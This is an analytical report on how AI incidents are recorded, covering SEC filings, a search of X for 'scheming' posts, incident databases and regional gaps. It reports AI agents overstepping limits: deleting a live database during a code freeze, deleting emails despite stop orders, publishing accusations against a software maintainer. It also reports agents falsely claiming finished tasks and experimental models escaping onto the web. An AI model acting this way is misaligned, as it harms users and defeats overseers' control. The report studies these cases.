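In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about risks that could matter to them. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether these filings mention the kinds of harm that companies' AI systems go on to cause. They matched the 9,001 incidents from the three public collections to 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident.

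In half of these cases, the companies did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Companies reported the incident themselves in fewer than 2% of cases.

The figure of one half depends heavily on which incidents the press covered. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and that the result may differ for others. It seems to differ in their data, where the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of their incidents, compared with 17%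 for the other 137 companies.

The study's figures imply that those 137 companies were responsible for roughly 470 of the incidents. If the press had missed another 470, and companies had disclosed them at the same rate, the share never disclosed would be about 55% instead of 50%. Diffuse harms to society probably go unrecorded more often than system failures do, and adding the unrecorded ones would raise the undisclosed share further.

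The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Some of the fall may have come from journalists writing more about failures that companies already disclose, such as false answers from chatbots, rather than from companies becoming more open. But the share also fell among system failures alone, from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, so a shift between broad types of harm cannot explain all of the fall. The companies involved also changed, with Tesla behind every system failure with a disclosure in 2016–19 and Alphabet behind more than half of those in 2024–26.

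The gap in advance disclosure between system failures and harms to society is better supported. It was 61 percentage points across all companies and 52 points among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds. Uneven coverage of different companies therefore cannot explain most of the gap, although the press may still have selected unusual examples of each kind.

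## How are AI incidents collected from social media, and can the posts be trusted?

The main effort to collect AI incidents from social media is a search of X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system seems to have acted against its user's wishes. It has found hundreds of cases, most of them probably missing from databases built from press reports. But most of the cases rely on a single user's unverified account, so they are more useful as examples than as a measure of how often such incidents happen.

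### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, built the system with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs describe what it found between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They define "scheming" as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what an AI system's users or developers want. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which need only be covert or misaligned, so an agent that openly deletes the wrong files can qualify. They do not report how many incidents were both.

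The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and included a word or phrase suggesting misbehaviour ("gaslight", "without permission") or alarm ("yikes"). A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts, including their images, and scored each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5, excluded those about experiments, and merged reports of the same event.

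| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage kept |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after deduplication | 698 | 78% |

That is one incident for about every 4,900 posts. Screening removed 3.2 million posts, and the study does not estimate how many good reports were among them. If one in 10,000 of the removed posts was a good report, the system lost about 320 reports, nearly half the number of incidents it finally counted.

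Deduplication removed 197 reports, 111 of them about a single case in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and type of action within 60 days. The last step was a check of every group with three or more posts. The paper calls this check a manual review, but its software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it.

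The researchers looked into the background of some of the 698 cases but did not verify them all. We therefore have no positive predictive value to compare with epitweetr's, and most of the cases are still signals in WHO's sense.

### What the scores mean

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, a plain error, or a claim without evidence | not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but incomplete or with other plausible explanations | not counted |
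| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an ordinary explanation less likely, but it is partial, minor or open to some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or with both elements | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

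Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest passing mark. With a threshold of 6, the total would have been 182.

The score also combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A 5 can mean a well-documented lapse of little consequence, or a serious one with half the conversation missing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a much smaller catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead gives separate scores for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to avoid detection. Of its 44 incidents, 25 had elements of both.

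### What a test on 52 posts can show

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts using the same rubric, and the researchers compared their consensus with the scores from nine language models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts, and 0.77 between their consensus and Claude Opus 4.6, the model that agreed with it most.

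Claude did about as well as another expert would have, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe its result as exceeding human agreement. Claude's agreement with the consensus isn't directly comparable to the experts' agreement with each other, because the consensus was usually the average of two ratings, which cancels out some of each expert's error. If the experts' errors were independent, a third, equally reliable expert would be expected to score about 0.76 against the consensus. Claude's performance relative to another expert is still uncertain, because the researchers picked the best of nine models on the same posts, and 52 posts give a rough 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.86.

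The bigger problem is that the test set wasn't representative of the real data. The researchers chose posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as irrelevant ones, whereas in practice only about one screened post in 200 scores 5 or more. When real cases are this rare, even a tiny error rate can make many of the reports false. If Claude wrongly gave a passing score to one screened post in 400, it would produce about 460 false reports, more than half of the 895. Yet a random sample of 52 posts would contain no such error nearly nine times out of ten.

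Claude also gave almost the same scores when it rated the posts again, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Because the experts saw only each post and its images, the test measured whether a model reads a post as an expert would and could not show whether the post was true.

### Fake screenshots, missing context and ordinary errors

A screenshot of a conversation is easy to fake. The scoring model is prompted to reject jokes, memes, scams and promotional posts, where fakes are more likely, and to consider whether the evidence is plausible. This should remove careless fakes, but a well-made one would look like a real screenshot.

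Links to shared chats are better evidence than screenshots because the AI company's own website displays the conversation, and the researchers consider such links impossible to doctor. They also usually show more of the exchange, so a reader can see whether the user asked for the behaviour. But a real conversation doesn't prove that the user's description of its consequences is accurate. Links also work mainly for chatbots. Most evidence about agents, which can delete files or publish things, comes as screenshots, so the evidence tends to be weakest for the systems that could do the most harm. The study does not give separate totals for links and screenshots.

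Exaggeration is harder to catch than fakery because the screenshot may be authentic. A user may leave out an earlier instruction that explains what the agent did, or describe a recoverable loss as a disaster. The prompt lowers the score when context is missing, but the score can only reflect the context given to the model.

Even a complete and honest report may mistake an error for intent. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), when Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, it answered yes, and it later generated the explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model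 asked to account for a mistake will usually generate a plausible account. Several of the study's examples rely on similar "admissions" after a user confronted the system.

The researchers' scoring prompt instructs the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They also acknowledge that poor comprehension may explain the more severe harms they found, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. They advise caution about incidents that rely on a model's written reasoning, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its output.

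Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had already criticised laboratory research on scheming along these lines. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too many human traits into the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes. The criticism applies more strongly to posts on X, where people are more likely to share an exchange if it seems sinister. This matters less for the incident record, because a deleted database is a harm whatever caused it, and both the AIID and AIM could include it without settling whether the AI intended it.

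### Two cases from first post to database

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that searching posts can warn of incidents within minutes, while incident databases may take days, weeks or months. Two well-known cases, the Replit data loss and a dispute over the software library matplotlib, allow a rough comparison. The dispute began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The dispute was the only incident in the study to score 8.

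| | Replit data loss | Matplotlib dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Incident date in the AIID | 18 July 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
| First public account | Lemkin's posts on X | The agent's own blog post, 11 February |
| Early coverage | AIM record dated 19 July; Fortune, 23 July | A developer's blog, 12 February; The Register, within about a week |
| Entry in the AIID | By the end of July | February to April, probably February |

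Lemkin was posting on X about his use of Replit as it happened, according to Fortune (2025). AIM builds its records from news articles, so the date on OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) suggests that the press picked up the story within a day or so. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is numbered just before the batch that Atherton lists for August to October, so editors added it within about two weeks.

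X was not the first source for the matplotlib dispute. The agent posted a link to its accusations on GitHub, where the library's developers work, and the software developer Willison (2026) wrote about the dispute the next day. The six posts about it in the Centre's data date from 12 to 15 February. The AI Incident Database's entry on the dispute, *Incident 1373*, was the twelfth in a batch of 109 added over three months, so it was probably added in mid or late February.

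In these two cases, posts on X were at most a day or two ahead of the press, much as they were for disease outbreaks. The AIID took longer, but probably not months. Both cases quickly became famous, though, and the delay is likely to be longer for obscure ones. Fast collection also helps only if somebody acts on the data or publishes it quickly. The Centre, for example, released its July 2026 figures on 28 August.

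The two cases also differ in how well anyone could check them. All five reports in the AIID's Replit entry come from the press but rest largely on Lemkin's posts, so they are not five independent confirmations. The best confirmation came from Replit's chief executive, who acknowledged the deletion on X and mentioned seeing Lemkin's post, according to Hackread's *Replit AI Agent Deletes SaaStr Network Data Without Permission*.

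Shambaugh himself wrote four of the six reports on the matplotlib incident. A fifth is Ars Technica's retraction of its story, which included quotations from him that a reporter's AI tool had invented. GitHub's public activity records were better evidence. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) uses them to show that the agent worked around the clock for 59 hours and published the accusations eight hours into that period. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it was still unclear whether its operator had told it to retaliate. The operator later came forward and shared the agent's instructions, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say did not explicitly call for such behaviour.

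The Replit case also shows how an old event can enter a collection as several new ones. It happened three months before the Centre's data begin, but five posts about Replit from October 2025 to January 2026 became five separate incidents when reviewers split up a group that the software had merged. According to the paper's descriptions, two are about a deleted production database, two are about a deleted codebase, and one is a round-up of several agents' failures. The first of these matches Lemkin's loss, including the 1,200 executives' records and the freeze. The codebase reports may also be about his loss, since one article in the AIID's entry describes it in almost the same words.

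Five incidents out of 698 make little difference to the total. But the reviewers checked only groups with three or more posts, and they assumed that posts more than 60 days apart suggested different events, a rule that is bound to count some retellings as new incidents. They also applied the rule inconsistently, keeping 11 posts about a deleted home directory as a single incident even though the posts spanned 90 days.

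### Did incidents rise fivefold?

The study's most widely repeated result is that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the share of those posts scoring 5 or more rose 2.9-fold, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Multiplied together, these two changes account for the rise in incidents.

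Random day-to-day variation is very unlikely to explain the increase. A regression over the whole period estimated growth of about 47% a month. Controlling for the daily numbers of screened posts and negative posts about AI reduced the estimate to roughly 27% a month, but the growth remained statistically significant. A change in the scoring model doesn't explain the increase either, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the posts.

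The 1.7-fold rise could reflect a change in reporting, in AI behaviour, or in both. More than 99% of screened posts did not qualify as incidents, so their number is a poor measure of how likely someone with a genuine case is to post it. That likelihood could have risen faster than general discussion of the subject. For example, users may have learned that a complaint with a screenshot gets more attention, or one widely shared case may have prompted others to post their own. Deduplication removes repeated accounts of the shared case but not the other cases people post in response. Old stories retold and counted as new incidents may also add to the rise, since there are more of them to retell each month.

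The number of agents in use was probably growing too. OpenClaw, the agent software behind the matplotlib dispute, came out in November 2025, and several new models designed for long tasks followed. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected heavy marketing to lead more people to use AI for riskier purposes. If the use of agents had tripled and the chance of a user reporting an incident had risen by 60%, reported incidents would have gone up 4.8-fold with no change in how agents behaved. Those two figures are invented, but the data don't rule them out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, changed reporting and changed behaviour as possible causes, without choosing between them.

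Later figures make steady growth look unlikely. The Centre now runs the system as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 (about 5 a day) and 306 in July (about 10 a day), according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March, so the rate had fallen by about half before it nearly doubled. If the count had grown by 47% a month from the end of the study, it would have reached around 60 incidents a day in July.

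July's rise also came during unusual press attention. By early August, The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) was discussing admissions by both companies that experimental models had escaped onto the wider web. Such news could make users more likely to notice and post about similar behaviour. It may also have had nothing to do with the increase. The published figures give only the number of incidents, not how many people were using agents, so wider use could explain the rise instead.

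### Why the AIID held so few of these incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. They do not give the number, but the AIID's total output supports the finding. By Atherton's count, the AIID added 108 incidents of all kinds from November 2025 to January 2026, while the study found 314 between 13 November and 8 February. Even if all 108 had been about an agent acting against its user's wishes, they could have covered only about a third of the study's incidents.

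The researchers attribute the gap to the press's low interest in technical failures that injure nobody. This probably explains much of it, since most of the harms they found were minor or easy to reverse, and a newspaper has no reason to report that a coding assistant deleted someone's folder.

Some of the gap comes from different rules about what to count. The AIID requires an alleged harm or near harm, while the study includes behaviour with no consequences, such as an agent that falsely reports having finished a task. If a new case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing incident, AIID editors can also attach it as a "variant" instead of opening a new record. The study counts six occasions on which Claude deleted different users' data as six incidents, but some of them might have been variants under the AIID's rule. The study's approach is better for estimating how often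 something happens because it counts every affected user.

The Centre's collection is not independent of the press either. Reuters had reported the collection's most severe case, a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot's responses contributed to a murder-suicide. When newspapers covered the Observatory's July figures, AIM's software recorded the coverage as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). Adding the two collections together would therefore count the July incidents once individually and again as a group.

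### Reddit, GitHub and other platforms

The study covered only X, and the Observatory still relied on posts there in August 2026, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Many X users are software developers or AI enthusiasts, so the results probably overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent AI in areas such as health care and education. They also miss incidents that developers can't post because their employers forbid sharing screenshots, and incidents that users don't recognise as unusual.

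Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect to find more cases on Reddit and GitHub but have not published a search of either. Reddit has long technical discussions in which other users can question a report. GitHub may be more useful for verification, because it keeps dated public records of what an account did, as the matplotlib case showed. But those records cover only public work, so they would miss a company's private code.

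## Which regions do AI incident records leave out?

The clearest measured gap is in Africa. About 18% of the world's people live there, but African countries account for only about 1% of the records in AIM and 4% of those in the AIID. Africans also use AI less than people elsewhere, which probably explains part of the shortfall but not most of it. In an older count of AIAAIC, the third public collection, the United States had far more than its share of records. Searching X is unlikely to correct the imbalance, because the main search so far uses English terms and looks for AI systems that act against their users. Most African records are about people who use AI to deceive others.

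### Africa, India and the United States in the counts

Iradukunda (2026) reports in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* that African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and about 4.2% of those in the AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. Most of the African incidents involved deepfakes, scams or fraud. Iradukunda does not explain what made an incident count as African.

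It is often hard to say which country an AI incident belongs to. In one AIID record, Meta's AI smart glasses reportedly exposed intimate footage of their users to human reviewers in Kenya, but the people harmed may have lived anywhere. Country labels in AIM, the OECD's monitor, are loose too. In early December 2026, it listed a story about encryption upgrades in global banking under "United Kingdom" and one about Tesla's plans for driverless cars worldwide under "United States".

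Of the 20 newest AIM records at that time, eight were labelled United States, three United Kingdom and three China. None was African, but that is weak evidence, because with an African share of 1.3%, about three in four batches of 20 would contain no African records.

The AIAAIC figures are older. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) sorted the repository's 905 incidents by country as of 5 May 2024. The table below adds a last column for comparison.

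| Country | Incidents | Share of incidents | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 1% |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 17% |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 18% |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Another 47 incidents had the label "Global" or "USA; Global". The seven labels listed so far were the most common, so no African country can have had more than 18 incidents. India was also underrepresented, although it has almost as many people as Africa and a large English-language press. No newer count by country seems to exist, and the shares may have changed since 2024.

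The American share probably overstates how many victims were American. AIAAIC's country label can refer to where an incident originated or where it mainly had its effects, so harm that an American company's chatbot caused in Lagos might be listed under the United States.

Studies that rely on these collections have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew on all three to assemble 1,331 incidents involving children. Its researchers did not record the country of each incident, so they cannot say which regions are missing, and they warn readers not to treat their figures as global.

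### Why Africa's share is larger in the AIID

Africa's share of the AIID is more than three times its share of AIM. The two collections draw on different news sources. AIM relies on what the OECD calls "reputable international news outlets", which reach it through a commercial news feed. Iradukunda notes that the AIID's editors also search regional sources, including African news sites and fact-checking services. A story in a small Ghanaian outlet can enter the AIID if one editor reads it, but it can enter AIM only if the feed includes that outlet.

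A larger share doesn't mean more African incidents. The percentages work out to roughly 190 African records in AIM and 60 in the AIID, based on each collection's total in spring 2026. AIM's figure includes hazards and probably more duplicates.

The cluster of Kosovo incidents suggests that a region's share of the AIID depends partly on where the database's editors have searched. In early 2026 Atherton searched news sources and fact-checkers across southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. At least 10 of the 109 incidents added from February to April concern Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia or Kosovo, which together have about 0.2% of the world's population. One of the 10 is a fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Seven date from 2023 or 2024, and local journalists or fact-checkers had presumably covered them at the time.

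Many of these scams work only locally. An Albanian video used the faces of a well-known emergency doctor and a television journalist to sell a "miracle" cream. Few people outside Albania would recognise either man, so foreign newspapers have little reason to report the scam.

Searching fact-checkers' websites affects which harms turn up as well as how many. Fact-checkers mostly examine videos, images and claims that are already circulating in public, so they find deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements. They are much less likely to discover that a bank's software has been refusing loans to the wrong people. Iradukunda similarly says that deepfakes and scams dominate the African records because harms inside institutions are harder to discover. Worldwide, too, scams using fake images, voices or video were the largest group among the AIID's additions from February to April, with 22 of the 109.

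African fact-checkers may also have worse tools. A 2024 AI Incident Database entry, *Bias in AI Deepfake Detection Undermines Election Security in Global South*, describes detection software that is less accurate for people outside the West because its developers trained it mainly on English and on Western faces. If the software fails to identify a fake, a journalist may never learn that AI was involved, and the case won't reach an AI database. The entry relies on a single WIRED article and gives no measure of how many fakes go undetected.

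### The gap per person and per user

The number of reports from a region depends on exposure, harm per unit of exposure and reporting probability. The simplest measure of exposure is population, which treats every person as having the same opportunity for harm. For AIM, dividing each share of records by the matching share of population gives:

- **Africa:** 1.3 ÷ 18 = 0.072
- **Rest of the world:** 98.7 ÷ 82 = 1.204

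Africa has about one seventeenth as many AIM records per person as the rest of the world, and one fifth as many AIID records per person.

Population is a crude measure of exposure because AI use varies so much. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The rate was 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, a grouping of mostly poorer countries. The report has no figure for Africa as a whole. South Africa has the highest rate on the continent, at 23.1%, but Egypt is at about 15% and Nigeria at about 10%, so 10% is a reasonable guess for all of Africa.

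At that rate, Africa would have about 10% of the world's AI users (18% × 10 ÷ 17.8). The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Assumed AI use in Africa | Africa's share of AI users | AIM: records per user elsewhere ÷ in Africa | AIID: records per user elsewhere ÷ in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% (world average) | 18% | 17 | 5.0 |
| 15.4% (Global South average) | 16% | 14 | 4.2 |
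| 10% | 10% | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 1.2 |

If 10% of working-age Africans use AI, adjusting for lower use cuts the gap roughly in half in both databases. The rest of the world still has 8.5 times as many records per user in AIM and 2.6 times as many in the AIID. For lower use to explain the whole gap, the rate would have to be about 1.3% for AIM or about 4% for the AIID. The first figure is implausible, and the second would require use in most of the continent to be far below Nigeria's.

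By the same method, the United States, where 31.3% of working-age people use AI, has about 7% of the world's AI users, but it accounted for 47% of AIAAIC's incidents in 2024.

The rest of the African gap must come from less harm per use, a lower chance of being reported, or both. The totals are not enough to tell which, but there is some reason to doubt that AI is safer to use in Africa. Iradukunda cites research in which models were more likely to give dangerous advice in languages with little training data, many of them African. If each use were twice as harmful in Africa as elsewhere, an African incident would be about one seventeenth as likely as others to appear in AIM.

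Comparing the two databases gives firmer evidence about reporting. Africa's exposure and its harm per use are the same whichever database we use, so the difference between AIM's gap of 8.5 and the AIID's gap of 2.6 must come from how the databases find, define and count incidents. Relative to the rest of the world, the AIID covers Africa about three times as well as AIM does, whatever rate of AI use we assume.

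These are rough calculations. Microsoft estimates AI use from its own products, adjusting for each country's devices and internet access, and counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day. Its estimates also leave out driverless cars and facial recognition, which account for many incidents elsewhere. If Africans use AI less intensively or encounter fewer driverless cars, the unexplained gap is smaller than the table suggests. Because its population is young, Africa also has slightly less than 18% of the world's working-age people. The incidents go back to 2020, while the estimates of use are from 2026.

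### AI use follows connection, and epidemics often don't

Outbreak surveillance has many of the same blind spots, including languages the software cannot read and districts with few reporters. But a blank area on an AI incident map probably means something different from one on a disease map. Cholera spreads where people lack clean water, and those places also tend to lack the clinics, newspapers and internet access needed to report it. Blank areas on a disease map may therefore contain some of the worst outbreaks.

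AI use requires electricity and usually an internet connection. A village with neither sends no reports to an incident database, but nobody there is using a chatbot either. Microsoft sets out the differences:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

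If internet access in the South rose to the North's level and the share of its connected people who use AI stayed the same, AI use in the South would reach about 21%, closing a little under half of the gap with the North. Microsoft adjusts these estimates for internet access, which partly builds in the link between access and use, but it is hard to doubt that the link exists in reality.

The largest unseen AI harms are therefore more likely to be in places with good internet access but poor news coverage. Iran, Laos, Belarus, Vietnam and Cambodia are among the 15 economies where the share of people using AI has grown fastest since the first half of 2025, with increases of 25% to 31%. All five have tightly controlled media. If AI use keeps growing there and reporting doesn't, more incidents will go unrecorded.

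### People who never use AI can still be harmed by it

The argument from exposure works well when the person harmed is the user, as when a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice. It works much less well for deepfakes, scams and automated decisions. People needed a Facebook account to see the Albanian cream advertisement, but they didn't need to use an AI product. The AIID also has a record of a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail after facial recognition software apparently linked her to a fraud case in North Dakota, which could have happened even if she had never used a chatbot.

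Iradukunda points out that attackers on other continents could use AI against targets in Africa. She also describes a July 2026 report on Boko Haram, an armed group active around Lake Chad, whose members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. Villagers without electricity could be among the victims. Uncovering the group's use of AI took a dedicated investigation, and an ordinary newspaper report of an attack would be unlikely to mention a chatbot.

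Most African records are about deepfakes, scams and fraud. Africa's share of AI users understates its exposure to these harms, while its share of population probably overstates it, because a deepfake advertisement can reach only people who are online. The right figure for online deception is likely between 10% and 18%, which would make the rate of AIM records outside Africa 8.5 to 17 times the African rate. The per-user calculation therefore probably understates Africa's shortfall.

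Automated decisions are even harder to assess. Nobody publishes a count of them by country, so exposure is unknown. A person in Nairobi who applies for a loan by phone may not know that software made the decision, so a wrongful refusal probably has almost no chance of becoming public.

### What the press in six countries writes about

The regional counts measure how many incidents reach the databases, but not what local journalists consider important. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which harms the English-language press covers in six countries. They searched a global news database for articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o then picked out 12,385 articles that described a negative impact and sorted the impacts into seven types of risk. One article could cover several types, and the table shows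 the three most common.

| Country | Articles | Outlets | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 69 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 18 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| India | 1,255 | 4 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 561 | 7 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% |
| Israel | 266 | 4 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% |
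| South Africa | 206 | 3 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% |

American outlets supplied 64.5% of the articles and South African ones 1.7%. Relative to population, the United States had about seven times as many articles as South Africa and 27 times as many as India. These ratios reflect which articles software can collect more than how much journalists write. Paywalls and dead links prevented the researchers from retrieving more than four-fifths of the articles they had selected, and they searched only in English, not in Hindi, Zulu or other languages. A database that collects news automatically faces similar obstacles.

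South African articles were the most likely to discuss socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses, inequality and weak regulation, with 44.7% doing so. Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries for every type of risk except privacy and security. But their tests treat each article as independent, and 148 of the 206 South African articles came from one outlet, the *Daily Maverick*, so the South African result may reflect one newsroom's interests. Even if the articles were independent, the 95% interval for South Africa's share would run from about 38% to 51%, which only just excludes the American figure.

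*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a companion study of the English-language press in 27 countries, found a similar pattern in a broader sample. "Societal" risks appeared in 55.6% of African articles, compared with 50.6% overall, and the African press wrote less about human extinction and loss of control than the press in any other region. However, the societal category combines job losses with deception and election interference, so the figure does not show which of these concerned African journalists most. The study did not cover South America.

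If the South African result is roughly right, incident records cover only some of what worries people there. The press often discusses jobs and inequality, while the incidents on record from Africa are mostly deepfakes and scams. This is probably largely because news-based databases over-represent sudden events, a bias Mengesha and colleagues also describe, and a gradual loss of call-centre work isn't a distinct event. The bias could distort the African record more than others, because with so few entries one type of event can easily dominate.

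### What a search of X would miss

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's search of X found 698 incidents, but the published results do not appear to break them down by country. That would be difficult because many posts lack a usable location. The study's design still gives a good idea of which places it would miss.

By most estimates, X has the most users in the United States and Japan, and China blocks it. The X study used English search terms, so it would normally miss a complaint written entirely in Japanese. Coding agents cause many of the incidents in the study, and Japan probably has many such incidents that the search cannot find. Microsoft reports that developers in Japan uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub in early 2026 than a year before, compared with growth of 78% worldwide, partly because models have become much better at Japanese. The language gap on X therefore affects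 rich, well-connected countries as well as poor ones.

Chinese incidents are more likely to appear on Chinese platforms. In January 2026, Tencent's Yuanbao, a chatbot built into the messaging app WeChat, reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help with code. People often share exchanges like this as screenshots, but a search of X would find this one only if somebody copied it there and described it in English. According to Atherton, the AIID has records of this incident and of Baidu robotaxis that stopped in traffic in Wuhan and stranded passengers.

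In much of Africa, South Asia and Latin America, people often share warnings in WhatsApp groups, which outsiders cannot search. Someone in Lagos who loses money to a deepfake scam may tell fifty relatives and neighbours and leave no public record. The X study would exclude even a public post in English about the scam, because the AI did what its user, the scammer, wanted.

Four invented cases show where the two methods overlap and where neither is likely to work:

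| Case | Databases built from the press | English-language search of X |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a developer's files in Texas | Unlikely, because the harm is minor | Likely, if the developer posts a screenshot |
| The same thing happens in Osaka, and the developer posts in Japanese | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A deepfake of a Nigerian doctor sells a false cure on Facebook | Possible, if a fact-checker writes about it | Outside the study's scope |
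| A lender's software wrongly refuses loans in rural Kenya | Unlikely | Unlikely |

X adds the most in the first case, which occurred in a country that already has more recorded incidents than any other. Most known incidents in Africa resemble the third case, so local journalists and fact-checkers remain more useful sources there than X.

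## How can anyone tell whether a rise or a gap in AI reports is real?

Checking whether a rise in AI reports is real requires an independent count of incidents and a measure of exposure, both from sources other than the press. At least rough versions of both exist for self-driving cars in the United States. Their crashes per mile appear to have fallen between 2024 and 2025, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. For most other AI harms, one or both measures are missing. Gaps between regions are even harder to check because the best independent records are American.

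### What could replace laboratory counts

Influenza researchers could score HealthMap against laboratory-confirmed cases. Nothing similar exists for AI as a whole, and perhaps nothing could, since a car crash, a fake video and a wrongly refused loan leave very different traces. For some individual types of harm there are partial substitutes:

| Type of harm | Best available record | Main weakness |
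|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator | No mileage |
| Investment scams that use deepfakes | Fraud complaints to the FBI | Most victims never complain, and those who do may not know that AI was involved |
| Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match | Cases collected by the American Civil Liberties Union | Only cases that reached a court or the press |
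| Chatbot replies that encourage suicide | OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning | Counts users who raise the subject, not harmful replies |

Only the crash reports come close to a laboratory count. The list of wrongful arrests cannot show what the press misses, because it relies partly on press coverage.

### Turning a vague worry into a question

Mengesha and colleagues, who separated exposure from harm and reporting, designed their framework for data this patchy. An analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. In one of their examples, the analyst asks how many people in the United States (subject) who use conversational AI for emotional support (opportunity) receive replies that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm (risk event)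 per calendar year (timeframe).

The wording of a question determines which data can answer it. A question about teenagers who died would need different evidence from one about harmful conversations among adults, and it would match far fewer database entries. Narrower questions are generally more useful but harder to answer.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each:

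| Tier | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A figure taken directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports | High |
| 2 | Estimates built from indirect data, such as surveys or company announcements | Medium |
| 3 | Experts' judgement of the plausible range | Low |
| 4 | Nothing adequate, so the analyst abstains | None |

Recorded incidents give a minimum for harm, but there is no equivalent for exposure. The analyst must abstain if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. The software that searches the incident databases also does not report a trend if it finds fewer than three matching entries in either period.

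The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

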